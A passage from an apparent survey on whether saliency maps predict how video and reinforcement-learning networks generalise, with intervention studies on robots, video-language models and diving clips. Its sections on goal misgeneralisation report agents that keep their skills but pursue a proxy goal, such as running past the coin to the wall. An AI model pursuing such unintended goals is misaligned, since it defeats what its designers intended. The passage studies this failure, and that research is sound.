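| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

Atrey and colleagues conclude that distance has at best a very weak effect. In the blur maps from ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were near, so watching more footage would have strengthened a viewer's belief that nearness made them brighter. But moving an enemy closer did not reliably brighten it, so nearness was probably not the reason. Enemies may have tended to be close in parts of the board that were bright anyway.

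These three claims concern two games, with one agent for each, and Atrey and colleagues say their choice of agent was arbitrary. Other claims might survive testing. But the study shows that reasonable readings of a saliency map can fail when tested, and that readers can't tell from the map alone that they will.

### Look, claim, change, measure

Atrey and colleagues don't recommend giving up saliency maps. They regard them as a tool for exploring, which produces ideas for experiments. Leavitt and Morcos say much the same about intuition in general, and show how to turn a vague idea into a strong hypothesis, one that predicts the size of an effect and names a rival explanation. Put together and applied to the tennis classifier, their advice gives a procedure with four steps:

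1. **Look.** Watch the maps for many clips, including some that the network gets wrong. Suppose the rackets are usually bright.
2. **State a claim.** "The rackets are bright, so the network has learned to recognise a racket's swing, and it will label tennis correctly in the street." The rival claim is that it recognises the court.
3. **Change the scene.** Film the same players in a car park, and film them on a court without rackets. As a control, make a change of similar size that neither claim says should matter, such as different shirts.
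4. **Measure behaviour.** Count the correct labels in each version, having decided beforehand which results would count against the claim. A new map is no substitute, because the Amidar maps stayed the same while play got worse.

Researchers can also change the network instead of the scene, as the CoinRun researchers did when they removed the saw feature and counted collisions. Either approach takes more work than looking at a heatmap, and real footage is harder to alter than a game. Each test also shows only the effect of the change that researchers thought to make.

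The Minecraft agent VPT, which acts on video of the game, shows why the later steps are worth the effort. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) reports that the agent's gradient maps passed both randomisation checks. While the agent chopped wood, the maps highlighted the tree, as expected. The researchers then offered it a choice between a real tree and a villager under a tree's leaves. The map was slightly brighter on the real tree, yet in one run the agent attacked the villager and then, as it normally does after attacking a tree, checked its inventory, which was empty.

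### Robots and video-language models

Robotics researchers have begun to follow this procedure. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied π0.5 and OpenVLA, two general-purpose networks that receive camera images and a written instruction. On long simulated tasks, about 60% of each network's attention to the image fell on the robot and the objects it needed. When told to turn on the stove and put a moka pot on it, the networks shifted attention from the stove to the pot at the right time. A viewer would probably say that the robot was following the instruction.

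To test explanations based on attention maps, the researchers hid parts of the picture and edited the instruction. Painting background over the target objects lowered π0.5's success rate by an average of 76 percentage points, so it did rely on them. OpenVLA's success rate fell more when the robot was hidden (69 points) than when the objects were (48 points). Hiding the background also harmed both networks' performance, although the attention maps make it look less important. Replacing "moka pot" with "frypan" in the instruction cut success from 75% to 30%, but other edits had little effect, and the robots often carried on with the familiar task. It was therefore correct to say that the network looks at the pot, but only partly true that it follows the instruction.

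Shi and colleagues also included a control of the kind the third step calls for. Blocking the route from the picture to π0.5's actions reduced success by 95.9 points, while blocking the route from the instruction at the same stage reduced it by 1.3. The collapse therefore came from losing the picture, not from the blocking itself. They caution that failures caused this way are not the same as natural failures under changed conditions.

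In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to link such tests directly to generalisation. They blurred random sets of patches in π0.5's camera images, 100 times per moment, and scored each patch by how much the robot's action changed when that patch was blurred. They calculated what share of the most influential patches lay on irrelevant things such as walls, reflections and unused objects. Across 41 tasks, 23 of them absent from training, the robot tended to fail more often when this share was higher (a correlation of −0.77 with success rate).

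This is a strong relationship, and the measure comes from interventions rather than anyone's impression of a heatmap. But −0.77 is the best result from five possible cut-offs for "most influential", and all the data points come from one type of network. Unfamiliar tasks may lower success and spread the robot's reliance over the scene, in which case the measure partly reflects whether a task is new. It could help predict which tasks a robot will fail at without helping anyone choose between two robots. Somebody also has to mark in advance what is irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a guarantee.

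The maps are now also used for training. *ActGaze* (2026) uses the results of similar interventions to train a robot where to look. Any error in the maps could then carry over into the robot's behaviour, which makes testing them more important.

The simplest way to change the scene for a video-language model is to remove the video. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B real videos, blank ones and random static, with either a neutral or a leading question. When the question was leading rather than neutral, the peak share of attention on a real video fell from 70.6% to 35.2%. The effect of blanking the video on the model's next-word prediction, measured by KL divergence, fell by about nine tenths, from 4.27 to 0.48. Someone judging by attention alone would conclude that the model still made substantial use of the video,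 even though blanking it would have changed the prediction very little.

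## Can a network look at the right thing and fail, or at a strange thing and generalise?

Even when a map is faithful and a viewer correctly names its bright region, a forecast of whether the network will generalise can be wrong. The highlighted feature may no longer correlate with the right answer in new material, or the network may use it badly, as when the Ms. Pac-Man agent ran into a ghost that its map had highlighted. Networks can also do well on new material by using cues that make no sense to people.

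### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained CoinRun agents separate from the ones whose features researchers had rated. The training set had 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right next to a wall, and only the coin earned a reward. For the test, they moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills after a distribution shift but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

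An agent that ignores the coin will still often bump into it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that an agent trained in the same way collected the moved coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels, while a program that just kept moving or jumping to the right collected it in 55.5%. They think the agent's small lead could come entirely from avoiding enemies and lava. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin was in view behind it.

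Langosco and colleagues drew saliency maps for the agent's estimate of its future reward. The maps highlighted the end wall and occasionally the coin, enemies and saws, which suggested that the wall mattered more than the coin but couldn't rule out that the coin mattered too. A comparison of 950 frames showed more clearly that the estimate was much higher at the end of the level and that having the coin in view made no discernible difference. A viewer who saw a map with the coin highlighted could reasonably, but wrongly, have predicted that the agent would fetch the coin wherever it was placed.

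The maps also missed what determined the agent's moves. When the researchers replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through, its estimate of future reward peaked just before the wall. An agent guided by that estimate would have stopped there, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The network had learned to predict high reward near the wall and to move right, neither of which is the same as seeking the coin. A heatmap can't highlight a rule like "keep moving right" or the habit of repeating the last action.

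### Mazes with more than one possible goal

The same thing happened in a maze game where a mouse has to find cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

More varied training helps, but the amount needed differs between games. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. In the maze, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in a fairly large region surrounding the corner.

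Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) that a wrong goal can survive training if the levels that expose it are rare. Suppose the total reward for a level is between 0 and 1, and going to the corner misses the cheese in a share α of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most α on average. If training accepts any agent whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, this agent passes when α is no larger than ε. For example, α could be 0.001 and ε 0.01. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of levels after training, and missing it loses at least 0.5, the agent can lose at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on average, although it lost at most 0.001 in training.

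Their remedy is to keep choosing training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. This made the wrong goal less common in their experiments but did not always remove it.

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had mainly learned the colour. A heatmap from training would have highlighted the yellow line whether the agent had learned its colour or its shape, because both occupy the same pixels.

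In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross, then trained some of them on a second goal. They tested each agent on all 276 pairings of 24 objects. Shape tended to matter more than colour, the opposite of the earlier result, so we can't assume that other agents will prefer colour. Agents trained on a second goal still favoured features of their first, so someone who knew only the latest goal could misjudge what an agent would do.

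The agents' choices were still fairly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the agent should usually choose the higher-scoring object. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the rest. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history with good accuracy, without anyone judging whether its features make sense.

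Inspection can work when it reveals the rule a model follows, not just where it looks. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no tests that a person can read. The agent solved a task in which the goal and lava never moved, but it had not learned to find the goal in general. After retraining, it solved versions with the goal and lava placed randomly, and its tree was still readable.

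### A cue that follows the action

In the CoinRun and maze tests, moving an object broke the link between a cue and the right answer. An agent's own actions can also break that link. In de Haan and colleagues' example, braking turns on a dashboard light, and a network can mistake the light for the cause of the braking. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the road hazard as a hidden common cause, since it makes the driver brake, which turns on the light.

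The wrong rule can fit recordings well. Suppose a driver brakes twice in 100 frames, for ten frames each time, and the light turns on and off one frame after the brake. The rule "brake when the light is on" misses the first frame of each braking period and brakes for one extra frame at the end. It makes four mistakes, so it is right on 96% of the frames, although it is useless on the road.

A faithful heatmap would highlight the dashboard brake light, and a viewer might well approve, since the light is related to braking. But the dashboard light is an effect of braking, while the brake lights of the car in front would be a good reason to brake. The heatmap doesn't show this difference, so the viewer has to know it already.

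The dashboard is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues tested the same idea in Pong, two other Atari games and two simulated control tasks. They added the previous action to the network's input, as a small number on the screen in the Atari games. The networks copied held-out expert moves almost perfectly. Yet those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, adding the number lowered both the error on held-out moves and the reward in actual play.

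To find out which cues to keep, they trained a network that could act on any subset of the features in a frame. They let it play with different subsets and favoured those that earned more reward. In Pong, this kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number. A person would have made the same choice, so sensible features were the right ones here. This isn't guaranteed, since the Pong agent whose map didn't highlight the ball still beat its opponent. But they had to let the network play to learn which features to keep, because held-out recordings didn't show this.

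### Patterns that people cannot see

The clearest evidence that strange features can predict well comes from still images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied tiny changes to a picture that people can't see but that make a network mislabel it. They argue that these changes exploit real patterns in the data that are useful for prediction but easy to disturb.

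They define a feature *f* as a number calculated from a picture *x*. With two labels, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, the feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after the most harmful small change to each picture. For example, a feature with an average of 0.2 is useful, but it is not robust if small changes can lower the average by 0.5, to −0.3, so that the feature points to the wrong label on average.

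To test whether such patterns are enough on their own, they altered a picture of, say, a dog until an ordinary network called it a cat, then labelled it "cat", although it still looked like a dog. They built training sets this way, trained new networks on them, and tested those on ordinary pictures with the correct labels. Restricted ImageNet is a set of photographs in nine groups, such as dogs and birds.

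| Training material | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, one fixed new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The altered training sets look mislabelled to a person, but the networks trained on them classified normal pictures far better than chance. The last row is the hardest test, because everything visible in the training pictures consistently pointed to a wrong answer. If the CIFAR-10 network had relied on what people see, it would have repeated those wrong answers on the test pictures, but it did so only 16.2% of the time.

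The patterns also generalised to CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set with a mild distribution shift from the original. The two CIFAR-10 networks scored 55% and 44% on it, better than their original scores would have predicted, given how other networks do on the new set.

They fail when someone deliberately interferes with the pictures. The next table compares ordinary training with adversarial training, which trains the network on pictures altered to mislead it as much as possible. It also includes a network trained on pictures rebuilt to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses.

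| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered pictures | Tiny harmful change | Change twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on rebuilt pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |

The ordinary network is the most accurate on unaltered pictures but fails when somebody tampers with them. Ilyas and colleagues cite earlier evidence that gradient maps of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people, and they prove a version of this for a simple classifier. Sensible maps may therefore be a sign that a network can withstand tiny malicious changes, even though the network with less sensible maps is more accurate on new pictures of the same kind.

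Researchers disagree about what the invisible patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the account of Ilyas and colleagues, and describes the patterns as noise-like and meaningless to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are tied to things people recognise, while others are independent quirks of the dataset. The difference would matter under a shift, because a fine pattern that is part of fur should be present wherever the animal is, but one left by a particular camera would disappear with a new camera. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some harmful changes only exploit a blind spot in one network and use no pattern in the data. A network that fails after a tiny change may therefore not have relied on invisible patterns.

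### When the background is good evidence

A background can be good evidence of what a video shows. If a blurred racket swing could be tennis or badminton, a person would look at the court too. Yet viewers often treat backgrounds as shortcuts, and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey, reports a widespread belief that networks fail under distribution shifts because they rely on textures and backgrounds that don't carry over.

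Suppose a swing fits tennis and badminton equally well, and 90% of such clips filmed on tennis courts show tennis. A network that uses the court will be right on 90% of those clips, while one that ignores it can only guess. The court still helps if the share falls to 60% in new footage, but if it falls to 30% because more badminton is being played on tennis courts, the network that uses the court will do worse than guessing.

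A map that highlights the court doesn't by itself show a fault in the network. To predict from the map whether the network will generalise, the viewer needs to know how often the court will appear with tennis in the new footage, and whether the network will still rely on the court when the players are clearly playing another sport. The same is true of the backboard that identified basketball in Li and colleagues' footage, which should work as a cue in most gyms but not when people practise passes in a field.

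### Should plausibility be a standard?

One argument for human judgement is that people know things the training data can't show. When the coin is always next to the wall, an agent's score on similar levels can't show whether it is going for the coin or the wall. A person knows that the coin is the point of the game and that dashboard lights don't cause hazards. People also decide what counts as success. In the maze with the yellow gem and the red line, the training reward doesn't determine which one is correct, so the designer has to choose.

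Armstrong and colleagues measured the effect of one such choice. Their proprietary method let the agent explore 50 levels with moved coins and no rewards, then produced two candidate goals that fitted the original training, which were in effect reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the correct goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels, up from 59.1%. When nobody chose and the agent pursued the average of both goals, it collected the coin in 65.4%. Ilyas and colleagues likewise conclude that networks will be both robust and interpretable only if their training explicitly includes human assumptions about which features to use.

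In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue, by contrast, that researchers should stop using plausibility to evaluate or improve explainable AI (XAI) methods. They define plausibility as the similarity between the network's explanation and a person's. In a review they cite, it was the most common criterion, used in 62 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation.

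They mainly argue that people need explanations most when a network has learned something wrong, and that a method chosen because its output looks sensible will tend to hide the mistake. Ilyas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the invisible patterns. As long as a network relies on them, an explanation can't be both faithful and meaningful to people, and methods that make maps tidier hide part of what the network uses. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that people ask for an explanation to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it is right.

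Jin and colleagues also prove that if explanations are equally plausible for right and wrong answers, a person working with a network can't be more accurate than the better of the two alone. Let *h* be the person's accuracy and *m* the network's. The person accepts a share *r* of the network's right answers and a share *w* of its wrong ones, and otherwise uses their own judgement. If the two make mistakes independently, the team's accuracy is

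t = h + m(1 − h)r − h(1 − m)w

If the person is right 80% of the time and the network 90%, the team's accuracy becomes 0.8 + 0.18*r* − 0.08*w*. If the person accepts 95% of the network's answers, whether right or wrong, the team scores 89.5%, slightly worse than the network alone. If they accept 95% of right answers but 50% of wrong ones, the team scores 93.1%. At the rates from Kim and colleagues' bird study, where people believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones, the team would score 87.7%.

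People may not look further once an explanation seems reasonable. *Sensible AI* (2022) gives the example of a radiologist who might not examine a saliency map closely enough to notice that the network relies on a coincidence. AI models that judge answers have a similar weakness. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 11 such models rejected answers about images less often when plausible explanations were added, even when a different model wrote the explanations.

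The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Jin and colleagues object to choosing an explanation method because its maps look sensible. They accept that training a network to use sensible features can be legitimate, and that plausibility can help with other measurements, such as whether people catch errors. Someone could choose a method for its faithfulness, apply it unchanged to several networks, and prefer the network with the more sensible features. Their argument doesn't rule this out, but it means someone would still need to show that sensible features are linked to success in those networks.

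Human judgement of what a network looks at should predict generalisation best when the object that defines the task stays recognisable and its surroundings change, as when somebody moves the coin or films tennis in the street. It is also useful when an agent's actions will break a coincidence in the recordings it learned from, provided the viewer understands what causes what. It is less useful on new examples of the same kind, where patterns people can't see and familiar backgrounds still predict the right answer. It can mislead when the sensible cue disappears, such as when a player hides the racket but the court stays in view.

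A correct judgement about how a network handles one kind of change may not extend to others. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) tested methods for making still-image classifiers more robust. Some methods consistently helped with changes in texture and fine detail but not with changes such as geographic location, and none consistently helped with every kind of shift. So a viewer who correctly predicts that a network will cope with a new art style has little reason to expect it to cope with images from a new country.

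## What do tests on altered videos show that inspection misses?

Researchers can test how a network copes with a new setting by changing the setting and counting the right answers, rather than predicting the result from a map. With video, they usually edit existing clips by cutting out the person, painting over the person, swapping the scenery or rearranging the frames. These tests don't require anyone to judge whether a feature makes sense, but researchers still have to interpret the count, because some alterations should make a good network fail.

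| Alteration | What the clip still shows | If accuracy falls a lot | If accuracy hardly falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the background | The person | The network needed the surroundings, or the cut-out confused it | The person was enough |
| Mask the person | The surroundings | The network needed the person | The surroundings gave the answer away |
| Swap in another action's background | Two cues that disagree | The network may have followed the background, which its wrong answers will show | The network followed the person |
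| Shuffle or reverse the frames | Every picture, in the wrong order | Order mattered | The pictures were enough, or the action looks the same in any order |
| Freeze the clip on one frame | One picture | Movement or the other pictures mattered | One picture was enough |
| Move to a new domain | The same task with a different look | The network needed something that changed | It could manage without whatever changed |

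A network that recognises a dive by looking at the diver should still be right when the pool is blurred, so a drop in accuracy is a bad sign. Accuracy should fall to chance when the diver is masked, and a network that keeps scoring well must be using something other than the diver.

The effect of reversal depends on the dataset as well as the network. Mänttäri and colleagues trained I3D, a 3D convolutional network, separately on two datasets and then played the test clips backwards. On Something-Something V2, the network's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell from 0.43 to 0.09. On KTH, a six-action dataset that includes the hand-clapping clip described earlier, it fell only from 0.86 to 0.80. A question can also seem to depend on frame order when it doesn't. *Before It Fades* (2026) gives the example of asking how a game of hiding objects ends, which a model can answer from the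 last frame alone.

### Divers without a pool and pools without a diver

In *Recur, Attend or Convolve?*, Broomé, Pokropek and colleagues (2021) used these alterations to compare three kinds of network on Diving48, a set of 18,000 short clips of competition dives. Its 48 classes differ in takeoff, somersaults, twists and body position, so the pool should be irrelevant, but the same venues can appear in the training and test clips.

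The three networks handle time differently. The 3D convolutional network treats it like a third dimension of space and slides its filters through it. The TimeSformer, a transformer, compares patches within and between frames. The ConvLSTM is recurrent, so it takes the frames in order and updates a stored state. The researchers trained all three from scratch on the original clips, then tested them on clips that showed only the diver against a blurred background, and on clips that kept the original background but covered the diver with a plain box.

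The robustness ratio used in earlier sections comes from this study. The 3D network was right on 30% of ordinary held-out clips and about 7.6% of the diver-only clips, so its ratio was 7.6/30, or 0.25. Guessing would be right 2.1% of the time, for a ratio of 0.07. The networks compared had four layers each, and the results are from the point in training where they reached 30%. The accuracies are calculated from the published ratios.

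| Network | Ratio, diver only | Ratio, background only | Accuracy, diver only | Accuracy, background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D convolutional | 0.253 | 0.257 | 7.6% | 7.7% |
| TimeSformer | 0.198 | 0.250 | 5.9% | 7.5% |
| ConvLSTM | 0.247 | 0.238 | 7.4% | 7.1% |

A network should have a high ratio in the diver-only test and a low one in the background-only test. Dividing the background-only accuracy by the diver-only accuracy combines the two tests into one number, which is above 1 if the network was more accurate with only the background than with only the diver. Broomé and colleagues calculated this number at several levels of ordinary accuracy, first for networks with the same layers, then for the best versions they could train, and finally for networks that each had about 14 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

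| What was equal | Ordinary accuracy | 3D convolutional | TimeSformer | ConvLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 30% | 1.01 | 1.27 | 0.97 |
| Layers | 35% | 1.06 | 1.24 | 0.92 |
| Layers | 38.3% | 1.09 | 1.13 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy only | 50.1% | 0.82 | – | 0.59 |
| Parameters | 30% | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Parameters | 35% | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Parameters | 40% | 0.74 | – | 0.78 |
| Parameters | 45% | 0.71 | – | 0.65 |

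With equal layers, the 3D network and the TimeSformer were always more accurate on background-only clips than on diver-only clips (ratios of 1.01 to 1.27), while the ConvLSTM never was (0.67 to 0.97). At 30% accuracy, the gap between the 3D network and the ConvLSTM comes from differences of only a few tenths of a percentage point. The gap is much clearer at 38.3% accuracy, where the ConvLSTM was right on 10.7% of diver-only clips and 7.2% of background-only clips, compared with 8.4% and 9.1% for the 3D network.

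The ranking changed when the networks had equal numbers of parameters. The 3D network then kept the largest share of its accuracy on the isolated diver at all four accuracy levels, and the ConvLSTM had the lowest ratio in the table only at 45% accuracy. The ConvLSTM's design stayed the same, but the 3D network gained two layers and the TimeSformer shrank from 85 million parameters to 14 million. At 30% accuracy, these changes moved both networks' ratios by more than the original gap between the 3D network and the ConvLSTM. Broomé and colleagues conclude that recurrence may help under a distribution shift, but acknowledge that the trend is weaker when the networks have equal numbers of parameters.

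On 20 diver-only clips and the matching clips that kept a whole box around the diver, the ConvLSTM's mistakes were also closer to the right dive than the other networks' mistakes. Its wrong predictions shared 57% of their attributes, such as the number of somersaults, with the right dive, compared with 44% for the 3D network and 33% for the TimeSformer. This suggests that the ConvLSTM had learned more about diving, but the sample is tiny and comes from the networks with equal layers.

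Every network lost at least 70% of its accuracy when only the diver remained, so none was robust in the ordinary sense. The background-only test may still have given the networks some information about the dive, because the box covering the diver moved and changed shape with the diver's body.

The researchers avoided backgrounds in a second dataset, Temporal Shape, in which a small object traces a circle, line, arc, spiral or rectangle over 20 frames. The shape can't be identified from any single frame. After training on a dot two pixels wide, the 3D network did best when tested on a five-pixel dot, but the ConvLSTM did better than it when a handwritten digit traced the shapes. None of the networks performed well when the digit moved over a noisy background. After training on the noisy version instead, the TimeSformer was the most robust. Larger versions of the 3D network and the TimeSformer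 also had better robustness ratios with the five-pixel dot, but this advantage shrank or disappeared with the digit. Even testing a network directly on one shift can therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform on a larger one.

### Could a viewer have foreseen the diving results?

A year earlier, Mänttäri, Broomé and two colleagues had compared the same two approaches, 3D convolution and a convolutional recurrent network (C-LSTM), by examining which parts of the video each network used. They drew Grad-CAM maps and searched for temporal masks on 1,575 clips from 11 Something-Something V2 classes on which the two networks did about equally well.

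| Average | I3D (3D convolutional) | C-LSTM (recurrent) |
|---|---|---|
| Bright patches per frame | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Size of a patch, in pixels | 33.7 | 26.7 |
| Distance of a patch from the centre, in pixels | 54.4 | 96.8 |
| Frames in the temporal mask, out of 16 | 6.2 | 9.9 |

The 3D network's maps had fewer, larger and more central patches than the recurrent network's, and its decisions depended on shorter stretches of the clip. In one clip, a single patch in the 3D network's maps covered both moving objects, while the recurrent network's maps had separate patches on the objects, the hands and the surface beneath them.

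To a viewer, these maps give mixed evidence about which type of network would do better with only the diver visible. The compact patch over the moving objects seems to favour the 3D network, especially as the recurrent network's patches landed mainly on the wall in a clip where the camera turned. In the recurrent network's favour, its maps stayed neutral until the action began, and it drew on more of the clip. The 3D network's patch often appeared in the middle of the frame before anything had moved, and in one clip it stayed there after the object had left, which looks like a bias towards the centre.

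The first guess, that the 3D network would do better on the isolated diver, would have been right in seven of the eight comparisons, although the network's lead was under half a percentage point in three of them. The ConvLSTM did better only in the comparison with equal layers at 38.3% accuracy. Still, a viewer could have defended either guess from the heatmaps. It would have been harder to guess which type of network relied more on the pool. As measured by the ratio of background-only to diver-only accuracy, the answer changed with the networks' size and depth, which a heatmap doesn't show.

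This is not a fair test of the viewer, because the networks and the data were different. The recurrent network of 2020 had 1.3 million parameters and the later one had 14.3 million. The 3D networks also had different designs, and videos of everyday objects on a table are very different from videos of competition diving. Some of the difference between the maps may not reflect what the networks used. On KTH, where the recurrent network had two layers instead of three, its maps broke up into an average of 32.6 patches per frame, against 1.1 for I3D. A finer grid in its last layer could explain much of that. Broomé and colleagues published no saliency maps for their diving networks. A proper test would draw maps for those networks on ordinary dives and check whether people could use them to rank the networks by the ratios above.

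### How much the scene gives away

Whether it matters that a network uses the background depends on how much the background reveals. Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, measured this with a network trained only to recognise places, such as kitchens and stadiums. They added a simple classifier that had to name the action from the place features alone. The scene bias of a dataset is

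B = ln(accuracy from place features / accuracy from guessing)

On UCF-101, a set of 101 actions, place features gave 59.7% accuracy, against 1.0% for guessing, so B, the natural log of the ratio, is ln(59.7) = 4.09. A dataset on which place features did no better than guessing would score 0. Diving48 scores 1.26, so place features still did about 3.5 times as well as guessing.

The researchers then trained an action classifier with two added objectives: its features should make the type of place in the clip hard for a second network to identify, and its action predictions should be uncertain when a box hides every person. The second network's accuracy at identifying the place fell from 29.7% to 2.9%. The researchers then trained the classifier further on three new datasets to test whether its features were more useful there.

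| New dataset | Ordinary first training | With the two demands |
|---|---|---|
| HMDB-51 | 53.6% | 56.7% |
| UCF-101 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Diving48 | 18.0% | 20.5% |

The relative gain was largest on Diving48 (14%) and smallest on UCF-101 (1%). Across seven train-and-test splits of the three datasets, it correlated with scene bias at −0.90. Choi and colleagues also show a few heatmaps that highlight the scene for the ordinary network, which gets the action wrong, and the people for the retrained one, which gets it right. A viewer who preferred the retrained network's maps would have picked the better network each time, but couldn't have told from the maps that the gain was 14% on Diving48 and almost nothing on UCF-101, because the size of the gain depends on the new clips.

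Zhou and colleagues placed people from one clip on the background of another, so that the person and the background suggested different actions. They then gave each network five labels to choose from: the person's action, the action that goes with the background, and three unrelated actions.

| Network | Chose the person's action | Chose the background's action |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only (video classifier) | 35.8% | 55.4% |
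| CLIP (matches single images with text) | 29.3% | 53.7% |
| InternVL3-8B (video-language model) | 40.3% | 48.8% |
| InternVL3-78B (same family, about ten times larger) | 45.7% | 48.4% |

Every network followed the background more often than the person. The larger InternVL3 was better at naming the person's action, but it followed the background almost as often as the smaller one. Giving the models more frames helped with both, as did changing the wording of the question. Telling GPT-4o mini to consider only the person reduced its background errors by 4.75 percentage points, and the best of 20 automatically written prompts reduced them by 9.85. How much such a model relies on the scene therefore depends on the frames and prompt it is given, so one map cannot reveal it.

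A model can avoid background errors without recognising the person's action. When CLIP had to choose among all 400 Kinetics labels, it never mistook a clip with a ballet background for ballet, but it named the person's action in only 10.9% of those clips.

One possible remedy is to remove the background before the network processes the clip. Zhou and colleagues tried this with a classifier for 50 actions.

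| Classifier's input | Ordinary clips | Person's action on a swapped background | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame | 49.9% | 9.6% | 0.19 |
| Person only | 23.5% | 23.3% | 0.99 |

The person-only network has an almost perfect robustness ratio, but it is wrong on more than three quarters of clips. A ratio near 1 shows only that the change made little difference, so it is not very informative without the accuracy. Combining both inputs worked better. One such network made modest gains on both ordinary clips, where it reached 52.0%, and swapped ones, where it reached 12.8%.

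### Measuring static bias inside the network

Background and static bias are not the same thing. A diver's body position in one frame is static, but it belongs to the diver. Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, estimated how much of a layer encodes static information of any kind, and how much encodes what they call dynamic information, which appears only across several frames. They made two types of video pair:

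- **Static pairs** have the same pictures in the same artistic style, but with the frames shuffled.
- **Dynamic pairs** show the same clip in the right order, but in two different styles, so the colours and textures differ.

If a layer's units respond alike to both members of the static pairs, the layer encodes what the pictures show. Let S be the average correlation between a unit's responses to the two members of a pair. The static share of the layer is

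static share = exp(S_static) / (exp(S_static) + exp(S_dynamic) + exp(1))

The last term represents pairs of identical clips, whose correlation is 1. With correlations of 0.9 for static pairs and 0.3 for dynamic pairs, the static share is 2.46/6.53 = 38% and the dynamic share is 1.35/6.53 = 21%. These percentages aren't a simple count of units. If the correlations are between 0 and 1, each share must be between 16% and 42%, so 38% is close to the maximum.

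The table shows the last layer of two classifiers. SlowOnly receives a few widely spaced frames, and FastOnly receives more frames that are closer together.

| Training data | SlowOnly, static | SlowOnly, dynamic | FastOnly, static | FastOnly, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 38.4% | 21.4% | 30.9% | 27.3% |
| Diving48 | 34.0% | 23.1% | 27.3% | 23.8% |
| Something-Something V2 | 30.7% | 28.2% | 21.9% | 31.6% |

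Diving48's creators meant it to test long-term movement, yet networks trained on it were nearly as static as those trained on Kinetics. Kowal and colleagues checked this by both training and testing networks on shuffled frames, so unfamiliarity with shuffled clips can't explain the drops in accuracy. Accuracy fell much more on Something-Something V2 than on Diving48 or Kinetics, so unordered frames are often enough to tell one dive from another.

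The measure has a weakness similar to the problem with heatmaps. Restyling a clip changes its colours and textures but largely preserves outlines, so a unit that responds to the shape of a motionless racket could count as dynamic. *Disentangling Visual Concepts Across Space and Time* (Kowal, 2025) extends this work and includes methods for controlling the bias during training.

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) applies a simpler check to newer networks that turn a clip into vectors (lists of numbers) for other programs to use. It compares the vectors for a kitchen clip played forwards and backwards, where a similarity of 1 means that they point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.37 for V-JEPA 2, 0.57 for VideoMAEv2 and 0.85 for VideoPrism. VideoPrism's output therefore gives other programs much weaker information about whether somebody is opening or closing a drawer.

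### Answering questions without watching the video

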